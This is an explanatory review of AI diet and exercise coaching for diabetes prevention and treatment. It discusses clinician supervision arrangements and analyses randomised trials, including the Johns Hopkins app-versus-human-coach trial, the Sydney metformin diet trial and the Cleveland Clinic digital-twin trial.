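# Diet and exercise coaching by AI under clinician supervision: evidence, safeguards and failures

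## What diet and exercise coaching involves, and how clinicians supervise it

Diet and exercise coaching helps a person change how they eat and move in order to prevent or treat a disease. It is a standard part of care for type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, both of which respond to food, body weight and physical activity. Dietitians, nurses, physiotherapists and clinical exercise specialists have long done this work, and AI coaches now do some of it. An AI coach is any software that gives a person tailored diet or exercise advice over time. It may write a week of meals, raise a step target or choose when to send a reminder. Some AI coaches work under a clinician who is responsible for the patient. Many people instead ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and no clinician sees the answer.

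One in five US adults use chatbots for diet and fitness information, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. In a late-2025 survey covered in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*, 59% of Americans who had recently used AI for health information had asked about nutrition or exercise, about as many as had asked about physical symptoms. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 44% of adults under 30, but only 17% of those aged 65 and over, use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as making sense of lab results. Diet was not among the eight, but if it follows the same pattern, the people most likely to use chatbots for it are younger than the typical patient with type 2 diabetes.

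### The coaching cycle

Type 2 diabetes develops as the pancreas gradually loses the ability to make enough insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar. Often the person's tissues already respond weakly to insulin. Clinicians track the disease mainly with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months by measuring the glucose attached to haemoglobin in red blood cells. The American Diabetes Association (2025), in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, sets the threshold for diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5%. Prediabetes, where blood sugar is above normal but below that threshold, is an HbA1c of 5.7% to 6.4%. Recent weeks affect the result more than earlier ones, so a change of diet can show up in less than the roughly 120 days that a red blood cell lives. Anaemia and dialysis can distort the result.

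Health organizations define prediabetes differently. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* notes that the World Health Organization has not endorsed using HbA1c to define it, and that the WHO range for raised fasting glucose starts at 6.1 mmol/L, while the American range starts at 5.6. Two trials in "people with prediabetes" may therefore have enrolled rather different people.

Medical nutrition therapy is individual dietary treatment of a disease, normally planned by a dietitian. Dietitians organise it as a repeating cycle, which *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* sets out in four steps: assessment, diagnosis, intervention, and monitoring with evaluation. The diagnosis is nutritional, so where a doctor records "chronic kidney disease" (lasting loss of kidney function), the dietitian might record "inadequate protein intake".

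A dietitian coaching a 60-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure starts by reviewing what she usually eats, what she can afford and cook, her medicines, her lab results and her history of dieting, including any disordered eating. The dietitian then sets targets. The American Diabetes Association (2025), in *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes*, recommends less than 2,300 mg of sodium a day and, for people with overweight, a weight loss of at least 5–7%, but finds no ideal split of calories between carbohydrate, protein and fat. The plan can follow any of several eating patterns. The 2025 US blood pressure guideline, in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, favours a heart-healthy pattern such as DASH (Dietary Approaches to Stop Hypertension), with less sodium, more potassium and little or no alcohol. The dietitian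 then helps her work through obstacles, checks her weight and blood results, and revises the plan when her health or medicines change.

There is good evidence that this coaching works when humans deliver it. According to the American Diabetes Association, dietitian-delivered nutrition therapy is associated with HbA1c reductions of 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points in type 2 diabetes, which ranges from a barely noticeable effect to a larger one than many drugs achieve. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, in *The Effectiveness of Medical Nutrition Therapy* (2025), summarised 25 systematic reviews and judged the therapy likely effective in prediabetes, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, among other conditions. The Academy is the dietitians' professional body and has an interest in a favourable finding, but it based its judgement on reviews with moderate or high certainty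 of evidence.

An exercise prescription sets the frequency, intensity, duration and type of exercise for one person. *Practical guidelines for exercise prescription in different clinical populations* adds that it should specify how the total amount of exercise progresses. For most adults with diabetes, the American Diabetes Association recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate to vigorous aerobic activity a week, with no more than two days off in a row, plus two or three weekly sessions of resistance exercise.

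*Integration of sports and exercise medicine into Saudi primary care* gives 40–59% of heart rate reserve as the intensity range for aerobic exercise in people with high blood pressure. Heart rate reserve is the maximum heart rate minus the resting rate. By the common estimate of 220 minus age, the woman's maximum is 160 beats a minute; if her resting rate is 70, her reserve is 90. Her target range is then 106 (70 + 0.40 × 90) to about 123 (70 + 0.59 × 90) beats a minute.

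Before a patient starts exercising, a clinician should look for conditions that make some exercise unsafe. Vigorous exercise can cause bleeding inside the eye or detach the retina in someone with advanced diabetic eye disease, and a person with nerve damage in the feet may not feel a wound forming. In people who take insulin, or tablets that make the pancreas release more of it, exercise can cause hypoglycaemia, which is blood sugar low enough to cause confusion, collapse or worse. The effect can last for hours after the session. Some of these patients need to eat carbohydrate before exercising if their glucose is below 90 mg/dL (5.0 mmol/L).

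Few patients get much of this attention. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covers three hours of medical nutrition therapy in the first year and two in each later year, unless a new referral records a change in treatment. The American Diabetes Association reports that fewer than 10% of people whose referral to diabetes self-management education, a broader teaching programme, is covered by Medicare or another insurer receive it. The main argument for AI coaching is that software can comment on a patient's dinner every night, which a dietitian with three hours a year cannot do.

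### Four kinds of software

"AI coach" covers programs that work in very different ways, and a result for one kind says little about another.

Programs with fixed rules follow instructions that people wrote in advance, such as showing advice on fast-acting sugar if a glucose reading falls below 70 mg/dL. A clinician can read every rule before release, but the program cannot give useful advice in situations its writers did not foresee.

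A second kind predicts how one person's blood sugar will respond to a meal. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the study that established this approach. Zeevi and colleagues fitted 800 people with continuous glucose monitors for a week, recorded 46,898 meals, and found that the same food produced very different responses in different people. They trained a model on blood tests, habits, body measurements, activity and gut bacteria, and it predicted the responses of 100 new participants. In a later cohort of 1,002 people, predictions of this type correlated with measured responses at r = 0.77, which leaves roughly two-fifths of the variation unexplained. The output is only a number, so another program or a person has to turn it into a choice of meal.

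In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which action brings the best result. In coaching, the action is usually a message and its timing. The program checks the current situation (time of day, steps so far, whether the last reminder worked), sends one of the available messages or none, and then records a reward, such as the steps walked in the next hour. Over many rounds, it more often chooses the actions that earned more reward for that person. If people have written all the messages, the software could still send one at the wrong moment, but it cannot make up a dangerous diet. The choice of reward matters a lot, because steps are easy to count within the hour while HbA1c takes months to change.

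Language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that write free-form answers. Because they can answer questions their designers didn't anticipate, such as one about a wedding buffet or a night shift, they can also make unexpected mistakes. Commercial products often combine several kinds of system, such as a language model that explains a glucose predictor's output and is constrained by fixed safety rules.

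### How a language model turns a record into advice

Suppose the same woman asks a language-model coach for a week of dinners. She takes an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, and a sulfonylurea, one of the tablets that raise insulin release. In a well-equipped system, the request goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary software collects her data. Diagnoses, lab results and medicines come from the medical record, meals from her food diary or from photographs that an image model converts into foods and portions, and steps, heart rate and glucose from wearable sensors.
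2. A program condenses the data, because weeks of sensor readings are too long and too noisy to use whole. Thousands of readings become a line such as "average 4,200 steps a day; glucose highest after dinner".
3. The software puts this summary into one block of text with the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and her question. Apart from its general training, that text is all the model has to go on.
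4. A search tool adds relevant passages from clinical guidelines and entries from a food database, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
5. The model drafts the meals and passes the sums, such as carbohydrate and sodium per portion, to a calculator.
6. Fixed rules or a second model check the draft for allergies and drug conflicts. The plan then goes to the patient, or to a clinician first.
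7. Her replies, meals and readings enter the next block of text, and the cycle starts again.

Steps 4 to 6 exist because language models alone are weak at exact arithmetic and at following rigid clinical protocols, and they sometimes make things up (Abdur Rahman, Dedousis and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Precision Nutrition*). Many systems lack some of the steps. Of the 21 studies in that review, only four used any biological content or measurements, and most of the systems tailored advice to what people like to eat. The review criticises the practice of testing such systems on invented data and concludes that a human expert needs to stay involved where the stakes are high.

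The third step explains much of how tailored advice goes wrong. If the woman tells a general chatbot only that she has diabetes and wants to lose weight, it could suggest a very-low-carbohydrate diet, which is defensible for many people in her position but hazardous for her. The American Diabetes Association warns against that diet for anyone on an SGLT2 inhibitor, because the combination can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A new routine of brisk walking could cause hypoglycaemia because of her other tablet. The blood-pressure guideline generally recommends potassium-based salt substitutes, but not for people who have chronic kidney disease or take drugs that reduce potassium excretion, according to the American Medical Association's *New BP guideline*. Strict calorie tracking may suit one patient but harm another who has a history of disordered eating.

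A dietitian routinely asks about these things. A language model can ask too, but it may not, and a patient who doesn't know that a drug matters to her diet has no reason to mention it. The health-policy organisation KFF found in early 2026 that 41% of people who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. The rest may have typed in the important facts, if they knew which ones those were. Giving the model access to the patient's medical record helps, although records go out of date and patients leave snacks out of food diaries.

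### Who checks the advice

Clinicians supervise AI coaches in three main ways, and a fourth group of users has no supervision at all.

| Arrangement | What the clinician does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Approves each piece of advice before the patient sees it | A dangerous plan can be stopped before anyone follows it | It takes clinician time for every plan, and it protects the patient only if the reviewer notices the error |
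| Monitoring with escalation | Steps in when an alert reports a set warning sign, such as very low glucose; the AI otherwise advises the patient directly | Patients get answers at once, and one clinician can cover many of them | Harm that matches no warning sign goes unseen, and an alert may come after the patient has acted |
| Accountable director | Answers by name for the whole service without checking each piece of advice | Someone has both the authority and the motive to fix a fault that affects many patients | No clinician may ever look at the advice that one particular patient received |
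| Unsupervised | Nothing | It is cheap, immediate and open to people who have no clinician | The patient has to spot the error alone |

Services can mix these arrangements. For example, a dietitian might approve the first meal plan and leave the daily messages to monitoring. The choice also depends on the software. A clinician can approve a fixed library of messages once, but a language model writes new text every time, so approving one answer does not cover later ones. The American Diabetes Association reports that diabetes technology lowers HbA1c most effectively when patients and their care team communicate in both directions. This supports keeping clinicians in contact with patients, but the finding concerns tools such as glucose monitors and connected meters and does not show which form of supervision is best for a language model.

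### Three sorts of evidence

Graded test cases are the quickest way to examine an AI coach. Researchers write descriptions of patients, collect the plans the software produces, and have experts score them. Researchers can deliberately include rare and dangerous combinations and count safety-critical errors, meaning advice that could seriously harm the particular patient who receives it. But no patient follows the plans, so these tests don't measure their effects on health. The descriptions also usually include every relevant fact, which real patients seldom provide.

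Patient trials measure what happens to people, including whether they follow the advice. Some are noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most a preset margin worse than the standard one. If the margin is 0.4 points of HbA1c, an AI coach passes only if the confidence interval excludes a result more than 0.4 points worse than a dietitian's. Trials are much worse at detecting rare harms. If none of 300 participants suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of participants.

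Incident reports describe harm to one person or the public failure of a service. A single well-documented case can prove that a type of injury is possible and show how it happened. We cannot tell from it how common the injury is, because nobody knows how many people asked a similar question and came to no harm. The exact conversation with the software is also often lost.

Zhang and colleagues propose a finer, five-level scale for research on AI in nutrition: technical accuracy, accuracy in new populations, effect on clinical measures, performance in everyday use, and outcomes that matter to patients, such as heart attacks or death. They warn against treating success at one level as proof of success at another. Graded test cases rank near the bottom of the scale. A trial that reports HbA1c reaches the third level, but showing that the patients also had fewer heart attacks would take years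 of follow-up.

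## An automated diabetes prevention programme compared with human coaches

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial to compare a fully automated AI coach with human coaches for preventing diabetes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University referred 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight either to a phone app with a connected scale or to a year of remote classes led by human coaches. After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-led group had met a set of targets for weight, activity and HbA1c. Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 11 studies of AI-driven programmes, of which the Johns Hopkins trial was the only randomised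 one.

### The Diabetes Prevention Program

The Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP) began as a US clinical trial in people at high risk of type 2 diabetes. In 2002 its investigators reported that, compared with placebo, intensive lifestyle coaching had cut new cases of diabetes by 58% over three years, and the drug metformin had cut them by 31%. Shaywitz (2025), in *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention*, describes the original coaches as relentless in pursuing and encouraging their patients, and reports that later programmes usually achieve about half the original effect.

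The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, now recognises local programmes built on the same model. Trained lifestyle coaches teach a standard curriculum, with at least 16 sessions in the first six months and six more in the second. Few people attend these programmes. The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), reports one recognised programme for every 45,000 American adults with prediabetes. Only about 35% of people referred take part, and travel, scheduling and cost put off many of the rest. The researchers expected the app to produce similar results to human coaching and to be easier to access, since it removes the travel and scheduling obstacles.

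### How the app worked

The app, Sweetch, is a commercial product that uses reinforcement learning to choose its messages. Mathioudakis (2026) states in *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, the slides for a talk on the trial, that the app "did not use generative AI or large language model".

The phone passively recorded steps, sleep, location and calendar entries, while the scale sent in the user's weight and the user logged meals. The software used these data to identify what was getting in the user's way, based on COM-B, a psychological framework that traces behaviour to capability, opportunity and motivation. An overfull calendar, for example, indicated a lack of opportunity. The app then selected a notification to suit the problem, perhaps a small goal or a cue to walk at a free moment, and adjusted later messages according to whether the user acted on it. Users could switch the notifications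 off but could not choose their timing or frequency.

According to a passage Shaywitz quotes from the JAMA paper, the algorithm learned which prompts, timing and content "elicited greater user engagement". Software rewarded for engagement can become very good at getting people to respond without making them any healthier. Only a trial with clinical measurements could show whether the engagement improved users' health.

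Summaries of the research obscure what kind of software this was. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of trials across medicine, lists the app under "Conversational/adaptive AI", the same heading as a chatbot for smokers. Ekwunife and colleagues distinguish the app from conversational chatbots, which they found for diabetes prevention only in two small feasibility studies of adolescents. The Johns Hopkins result is therefore not evidence about ChatGPT, even if it is cited as proof that "AI coaching works".

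The researchers referred each person in the other group to one of four CDC-recognised programmes. They had planned for in-person classes, but the classes moved to video because of the pandemic. The researchers paid the fees and paused enrolment whenever no class was due to start within 30 days, which spared participants some of the waiting that patients normally face. After referral, they did not encourage anyone in either group to open the app or attend a class.

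### The targets and the result

To count as a success, a participant had to keep HbA1c below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, throughout the year and meet at least one of three targets at 12 months:

- a weight loss of at least 5%;
- a weight loss of at least 4%, plus an average of at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week;
- a fall in HbA1c of at least 0.2 percentage points, which counted only for people who started between 5.7% and 6.4%.

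The CDC uses these benchmarks to judge programmes. Study staff weighed the participants and tested their blood. Participants also wore a wrist monitor for one week a month, so the activity figures did not depend on their memory.

The researchers ran a noninferiority trial, with a margin of 15 percentage points, because finding no difference between the groups would not have shown that they were equal. A small trial can easily miss a real difference.

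In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), against 59 of 185 in the human-led group (31.9%), a difference of −0.2 points. Chance alone would make that difference vary from one trial to another. Its standard error can be estimated from the two proportions:

√(0.317 × 0.683 / 183 + 0.319 × 0.681 / 185) ≈ 0.0486, or 4.86 points.

The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference, which gives −0.2 − (1.645 × 4.86) ≈ −8.2 points, matching the published figure. This is well above the −15-point margin, so the app met the criterion for non-inferiority.

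The 15-point margin was generous. To calculate how many people to enrol, Abusamaan and colleagues assumed that half of each group would succeed. They expected 30–40% to succeed, but used 50% because it requires the most participants. This gave 138 people per group, which they raised to 184 to allow for a quarter dropping out. If half of the human-led group had succeeded, an app that fell 15 points short would still have had 70% as many successes. Only 31.9% of that group succeeded, so a 15-point shortfall would have left the app with 53% as many. By the calculation above, the app would have passed with 46 successes instead of the 58 it had.

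The confidence limit is therefore more informative than the word "noninferior", because it indicates that the app's true success rate was probably at least three-quarters of the human-led programmes' rate. By the same calculation, the app could have been almost 8 percentage points better.

Ekwunife and colleagues set out the results for each target:

| Result at 12 months | App | Human-led | Difference (points) | Lower limit (points) |
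|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite outcome | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) | −0.2 | −8.2 |
| Weight loss of at least 5% | 31 of 183 (16.9%) | 37 of 185 (20.0%) | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Weight loss of at least 4% plus 150 minutes of activity a week | 23 of 183 (12.6%) | 23 of 185 (12.4%) | +0.1 | −5.5 |
| HbA1c fall of at least 0.2 points | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 0.0 | −9.1 |

The abstract of their review mistakenly gives the third row as the combined outcome, so other sources may report 12.6% and 12.4% as the trial's main result. The human-led group did slightly better only on the weight target, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Most participants in both groups met none of the targets.

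### Referral and coaching

The researchers compared referral to the app with referral to a human-led programme, and they counted everyone they referred, including people who never started. In the app group, 93.4% started the programme and 63.9% completed it, against 82.7% and 50.3% in the human-led group. The completion criteria differed, however. People in the human-led group had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months, while those in the app group needed only eight weeks of engagement with the app. Both groups also had to stay involved over a span of at least nine months.

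Shaywitz points out that if fewer people started with a human coach and the groups still tied, the coaches must have done slightly better with the people they reached. If nobody succeeded without starting, the success rate among starters was 38.6% with human coaches (59 of 153) and 33.9% with the app (58 of 171). The inference is plausible but uncertain, because some people who never started may have lost weight anyway. Comparing only the starters is also unfair, because those who got through the scheduling for a live class were probably more determined than those who only had to install an app.

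Poor attendance also makes noninferiority easier to show. If nobody in either group had followed their programme, both groups would have had similar results, and the app could have been judged noninferior without helping anyone. About half of the human-led group and over a third of the app group did not complete their programme. Mathioudakis and colleagues reported that their sensitivity analyses gave consistent findings. In the later talk, Mathioudakis also defended the human-led group as a fair standard because its results resembled those of ordinary community programmes. The comparison of referrals is useful for a doctor deciding where to send a patient, but it does not show which programme would be better for a patient who would reliably attend either.

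### No untreated group

The trial had no group without a programme, so it cannot show how many participants would have met a target on their own. This matters most for the HbA1c target, because a fall of 0.2 points could come from ordinary variation between tests, and people who enter a study after a high reading tend to have a lower one next time even if nothing has changed.

Some of the 35 people in each Johns Hopkins group who met the HbA1c target would probably have met it without any coaching. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes an earlier trial, Alive-PD, which compared an automated programme of emails, web pages and phone messages with usual care in adults with prediabetes. After six months, average HbA1c had fallen by 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 points with usual care. The average fall with usual care was close to the fall that counted as a success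 at Johns Hopkins. The populations and the length of follow-up differ, so we can't subtract one trial's result from the other's.

Alive-PD also offers some reassurance, because the automated programme improved weight and blood sugar more than usual care did. But Alive-PD used different software with its own rules for setting goals, so its success does not show how much Sweetch contributed.

The case for the app is therefore indirect. Coaching prevented diabetes in the original DPP, community programmes now deliver a weaker version of that coaching, and the app roughly matched a few of those programmes on short-term measures. This does not show that the app cuts diabetes by 58%. Leigh Perreault's editorial accompanying the trial, as summarised in ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025), objects that the targets stand in for new cases of diabetes and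 that the participants were relatively motivated and comfortable with technology. The participants were also fairly active at the start. In the part of the app group that the researchers later analysed separately, the median participant initially recorded 250 minutes of moderate to vigorous activity a week.

### Exclusions and safety monitoring

Nobody in the trial had diabetes when it began. The researchers excluded anyone who had taken a glucose-lowering drug in the past three months, which would rule out the woman in the previous section, who takes an SGLT2 inhibitor and a sulfonylurea. The rule removed the people most likely to develop hypoglycaemia when they eat less or walk more. The trial therefore doesn't show whether an app is safe for people on such drugs.

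Abusamaan and colleagues list many other exclusions. Those that bear most on safety are:

- a heart attack, heart failure or stroke in the past six months, a pacemaker or other implanted electronic device, or a narrowed aortic valve;
- any condition that, in the judgement of the person's primary care clinician, made moderate exercise unsuitable;
- a diagnosed eating disorder, a major psychiatric disorder, dementia, or alcohol or drug misuse;
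- pregnancy, recent cancer, dialysis, or recent or planned weight-loss surgery.

The trial excluded some conditions, such as anaemia, mainly because they distort HbA1c. But the full list of exclusions kept out many of the people whom standard diet and exercise advice could injure. It included dialysis but not the milder stages of chronic kidney disease. Anyone can download a wellness app, so someone with a past eating disorder may start daily weigh-ins without a clinician knowing.

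Clinicians were involved mostly at the start of the trial, when they judged whether people were fit to exercise. The research team then made the referral in place of the primary care doctor. Participants kept their usual doctors, but no clinician approved the app's messages before they were sent. In the terms used earlier, the coaching itself was unsupervised, although clinicians had screened the participants.

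The trial also had safety monitoring that an ordinary app user does not get. Staff measured weight and HbA1c at six and 12 months and asked about adverse events, which they graded from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). If an event looked life-threatening, the coordinator had to call or message the lead investigator promptly. Five severe events probably related to the programme would have triggered a report to the ethics board, the trial's funder (the US National Institutes of Health) and an independent safety board that met at least once a year. This monitoring could detect blood sugar that had risen into the diabetic range, but it was slower to pick up injuries, because someone who hurt a knee in the second month might not mention it until the six-month visit.

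The protocol describes the programme as low-risk, with no adverse events expected. Neither the abstract of the JAMA paper nor Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement, *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), gives a count of adverse events in either group. An earlier three-month pilot of the same app enrolled 55 people, and MobiHealthNews' *Johns Hopkins study* reports no injuries or emergency visits associated with it. Even if none of the 183 people in the app group had suffered a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 60 under the rule of three.

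Johns Hopkins Medicine discloses that Sweetch Health and the human-led programmes received payment for their services, and that one investigator and the university earn royalties from a different online diabetes prevention programme.

### Equal outcomes and lower satisfaction

In 2026 Lalani and other members of the team published a follow-up on what the participants thought of their programmes. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that people in the app group began after about 11 days, compared with 26 days in the human-led group. The app group could have started sooner if the researchers had not held back the scale and instructions for over a week to record everyone's normal activity. App use was also steadier over the year than class attendance.

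Participants nevertheless rated the human-led programmes higher on every part of a 30-item questionnaire, with the widest gap in overall satisfaction. The app's highest score on any part was below the human-led programmes' lowest. At 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-led group said they would have preferred the app.

Several explanations could reconcile this with the equal outcomes. The simplest is that more people started the app programme, and started earlier, which made up for its weaker appeal. The human coaches may also have been somewhat more effective, but the trial was too small to show it, since the confidence interval allows for a gap of up to 8 points. Or people may have valued the company of a group and a coach even though it did not help them lose more weight.

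A closer study of the app group points to another explanation, that the scale and the tracking produced most of the benefit. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, analysed 151 people who had 12-month results and had not started a drug that could affect them. Of the 128 who rated the app's features, half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and nearly as many said so of weight tracking (47%) and activity tracking (45%). A connected scale and a step counter can provide these features without reinforcement learning. Only 29% said the push notifications, the part the AI personalised, had helped.

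The ratings are opinions, and a well-timed reminder might change what someone does even if they don't remember it a year later. But a study in rural India, which Ekwunife and colleagues include in their review, is consistent with them. Adults who received AI-personalised WhatsApp messages for six months had the same change in body mass index as those who received fixed messages. The study was not randomised, so it is weak evidence on its own. A trial could test whether personalisation helps by giving one group the full app, another the same scale and tracker with fixed reminders, and a third usual care.

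The median participant opened the app on 98 days out of about 330, and use declined over the year. The third of participants who used it most had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the composite outcome compared with the third who used it least (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.0). Lalani and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. Motivated people may both open an app more and eat less, and people who are losing weight have a reason to keep using it. The randomised comparison supports this caution, since the app group had a higher completion rate but no better results.

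The people who used the app most were the oldest, with a median age of 65, compared with 52 among those who used it least. The researchers had expected younger, more technically confident people to do best with the app. Heavier people used it less, which is a concern for a programme meant to reach those at highest risk.

Lower satisfaction could matter more in ordinary care than it did in the trial. The researchers enrolled only people willing to accept either programme, so anyone who strongly disliked the idea of an automated coach or a weekly class probably stayed away. In a clinic, such patients may turn down the referral. In an interview for Consultant360's *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention*, Mathioudakis proposed research on how to match people to programmes beforehand, since some want to answer to a coach and others want flexibility. The preference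 figures support offering a choice, as a sizeable minority in each group preferred the other group's programme.

Developers may instead try to make the app feel more like a coach. The version in the trial was not conversational, and Mathioudakis lists a "Sweetch 2.0" with a language model among the future directions. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026), a summary of the same talk, suggests that language models could supply some of the trust and human connection that automated programmes lack. However, a conversational version would write its own advice and would need a separate trial.

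## AI-guided diets for people taking diabetes medication

The Johns Hopkins trial excluded anyone who had recently taken a glucose-lowering drug, yet most people with type 2 diabetes take at least one. Two other randomised trials combined AI-guided diets with such drugs. In Sydney, adults who started metformin together with an AI-guided diet did no better than those who started it with standard advice to eat a low-fat, high-fibre diet. At the Cleveland Clinic, 71% of people on Twin Health's programme brought their HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with 2.4% of those in usual care. Both programmes used software that predicts how a person's blood sugar will respond to a meal. Twin Health's programme also had health coaches, and clinicians who adjusted prescriptions as patients' diets changed.

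### Metformin with an algorithm's diet

Metformin, usually the first drug for type 2 diabetes, mainly reduces the glucose that the liver releases. It rarely causes hypoglycaemia on its own, so it is one of the safer drugs to combine with a new diet. Many people still miss their glucose targets on metformin and a weight-control diet. *Rationale and design of a randomised controlled trial testing the effect of personalised diet* (2020) describes a trial designed to test whether a personalised diet would help them.

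Researchers at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research gave every participant 1.5 g of metformin a day. According to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Personalised Medicine in Pre-diabetes and Early Type 2 Diabetes*, one group also followed menus from the algorithm that Zeevi and colleagues developed at the Weizmann Institute of Science. The other group followed standard Australian guidance to eat less fat and more fibre.

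Uluturk and colleagues published the results in *Communications Medicine* on 19 November 2026. The figures here come from Хусаинов's Russian-language news report on the paper, *Диета по алгоритму не превзошла обычное здоровое питание при старте метформина*. The researchers screened 842 people and randomised 151, of whom 13 never started. They analysed the other 138, 66 on the algorithm's diet and 72 on the standard one. Three-quarters had prediabetes and the rest had early type 2 diabetes. Their average HbA1c was 6.0%.

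After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.26 percentage points with the algorithm's diet (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and by 0.29 points with the standard diet (0.21 to 0.36). The difference was 0.02 points in favour of the standard diet, with a confidence interval from 0.11 points in favour of the algorithm's diet to 0.16 points in favour of the standard diet. Weight loss was also similar, at 4.6 kg (5.2%) with the algorithm's diet and 4.4 kg (4.9%) with the standard diet. Ten people dropped out of each group.

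The researchers planned to enrol 212 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, but the pandemic slowed recruitment. The shortfall matters less because the interval still rules out a 0.4-point advantage, and its most favourable end is only about half of the 0.2-point fall that counted as a success at Johns Hopkins.

Because everyone started metformin, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from food. People who start at 6.0% also have little room to improve, so the algorithm might help someone at 8% more. Short-term swings in blood sugar shrank slightly more with the algorithm's diet, but the researchers considered the difference clinically minor. They also could not be sure that personalisation caused it, since the algorithm's menus may have contained less carbohydrate.

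An earlier trial had a better result. *Personalized Postprandial Glucose Response–Targeting Diet Versus Mediterranean Diet for Glycemic Control* (2021) reports that in 225 adults with prediabetes, a diet built on glucose predictions lowered HbA1c more than a Mediterranean diet did, and cut the time blood sugar spent above 140 mg/dL. The two trials differed in their comparison diets and in their patients' circumstances. Together, they suggest that glucose prediction sometimes adds a modest benefit, and that someone starting metformin loses little by following ordinary healthy-eating advice instead.

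The Garvan Research Foundation and St Vincent's Clinic Foundation paid for the Sydney trial, and its researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

### The Cleveland Clinic trial of a "digital twin"

Twin Health's product is named after a computer model of one person's metabolism, which is updated with sensor readings. Participants wore a glucose monitor and an activity tracker, and used a connected scale and blood-pressure meter. The software combined these readings with laboratory tests to predict how each person's blood sugar would respond to particular foods. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes in Patients*, the app coloured each food green (recommended), orange (eat in moderation) or red (discouraged), and people could scan a bar code in a shop to see the colour. They ate until they were full, with no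 calorie limit. The app also set a target of 5,000 steps a day, later rising to at least 7,000, and encouraged three 20-minute sessions of resistance training a week. Accounts of the trial describe machine-learning predictions and do not mention a language model.

The programme group had a lot of human help. Coaches messaged participants every day for the first 10 days and as needed afterwards, and held video calls at two weeks and at one, three, six, nine and 12 months. The app advised patients directly about food, but licensed clinicians supervised changes to their diabetes drugs, guided by the glucose readings. The care team also included nurses, according to Halsey (2025), in *Use of Digital Twin Technology Enabled Significant HbA1c Reduction and Medication Tapering*.

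Patients in the comparison group saw Cleveland Clinic's diabetes specialists and primary care doctors, according to Veeva's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment*. Twin Health says the study added nothing to this care. The trial therefore compared a combination of software, sensors, coaching and closer medical attention with ordinary appointments, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed.

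Thirteen primary care doctors helped to recruit 150 adults with type 2 diabetes and a body mass index of at least 27. They had lived with diabetes for about nine years, and their average HbA1c was 7.2%. The researchers assigned 100 to the programme and 50 to usual care. Pantalone, Xiao and colleagues, in *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications*, give these results at 12 months:

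| Result | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c below 6.5% with no glucose-lowering drug except metformin | 71.0% (95% interval 60.1 to 80.0) | 2.4% (0.5 to 11.6) |
| Same result, sustained for at least 90 days | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Average change in HbA1c | −1.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Average change in weight | −8.6% | −4.6% |

Twelve people left the programme group before the end, and two left usual care. These dropouts cannot explain a gap this large. Even if the 71% applied only to the 88 people who stayed, and all 12 who left had failed, the success rate would still be about 62%.

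The 2.4% figure should be interpreted more carefully. A patient in usual care whose HbA1c fell to 6.3% on a GLP-1 drug, a type that curbs appetite and raises insulin release after meals, counted as a failure. To count as a success, that patient needed a doctor willing to stop a drug that was working. Usual-care patients finished the year with an average HbA1c of about 6.9%, just inside the American Diabetes Association's general goal of below 7%, and few doctors would take drugs away from someone at that level. The main outcome therefore partly measures whether anyone tried to reduce the drugs, which was the purpose of only one group's care.

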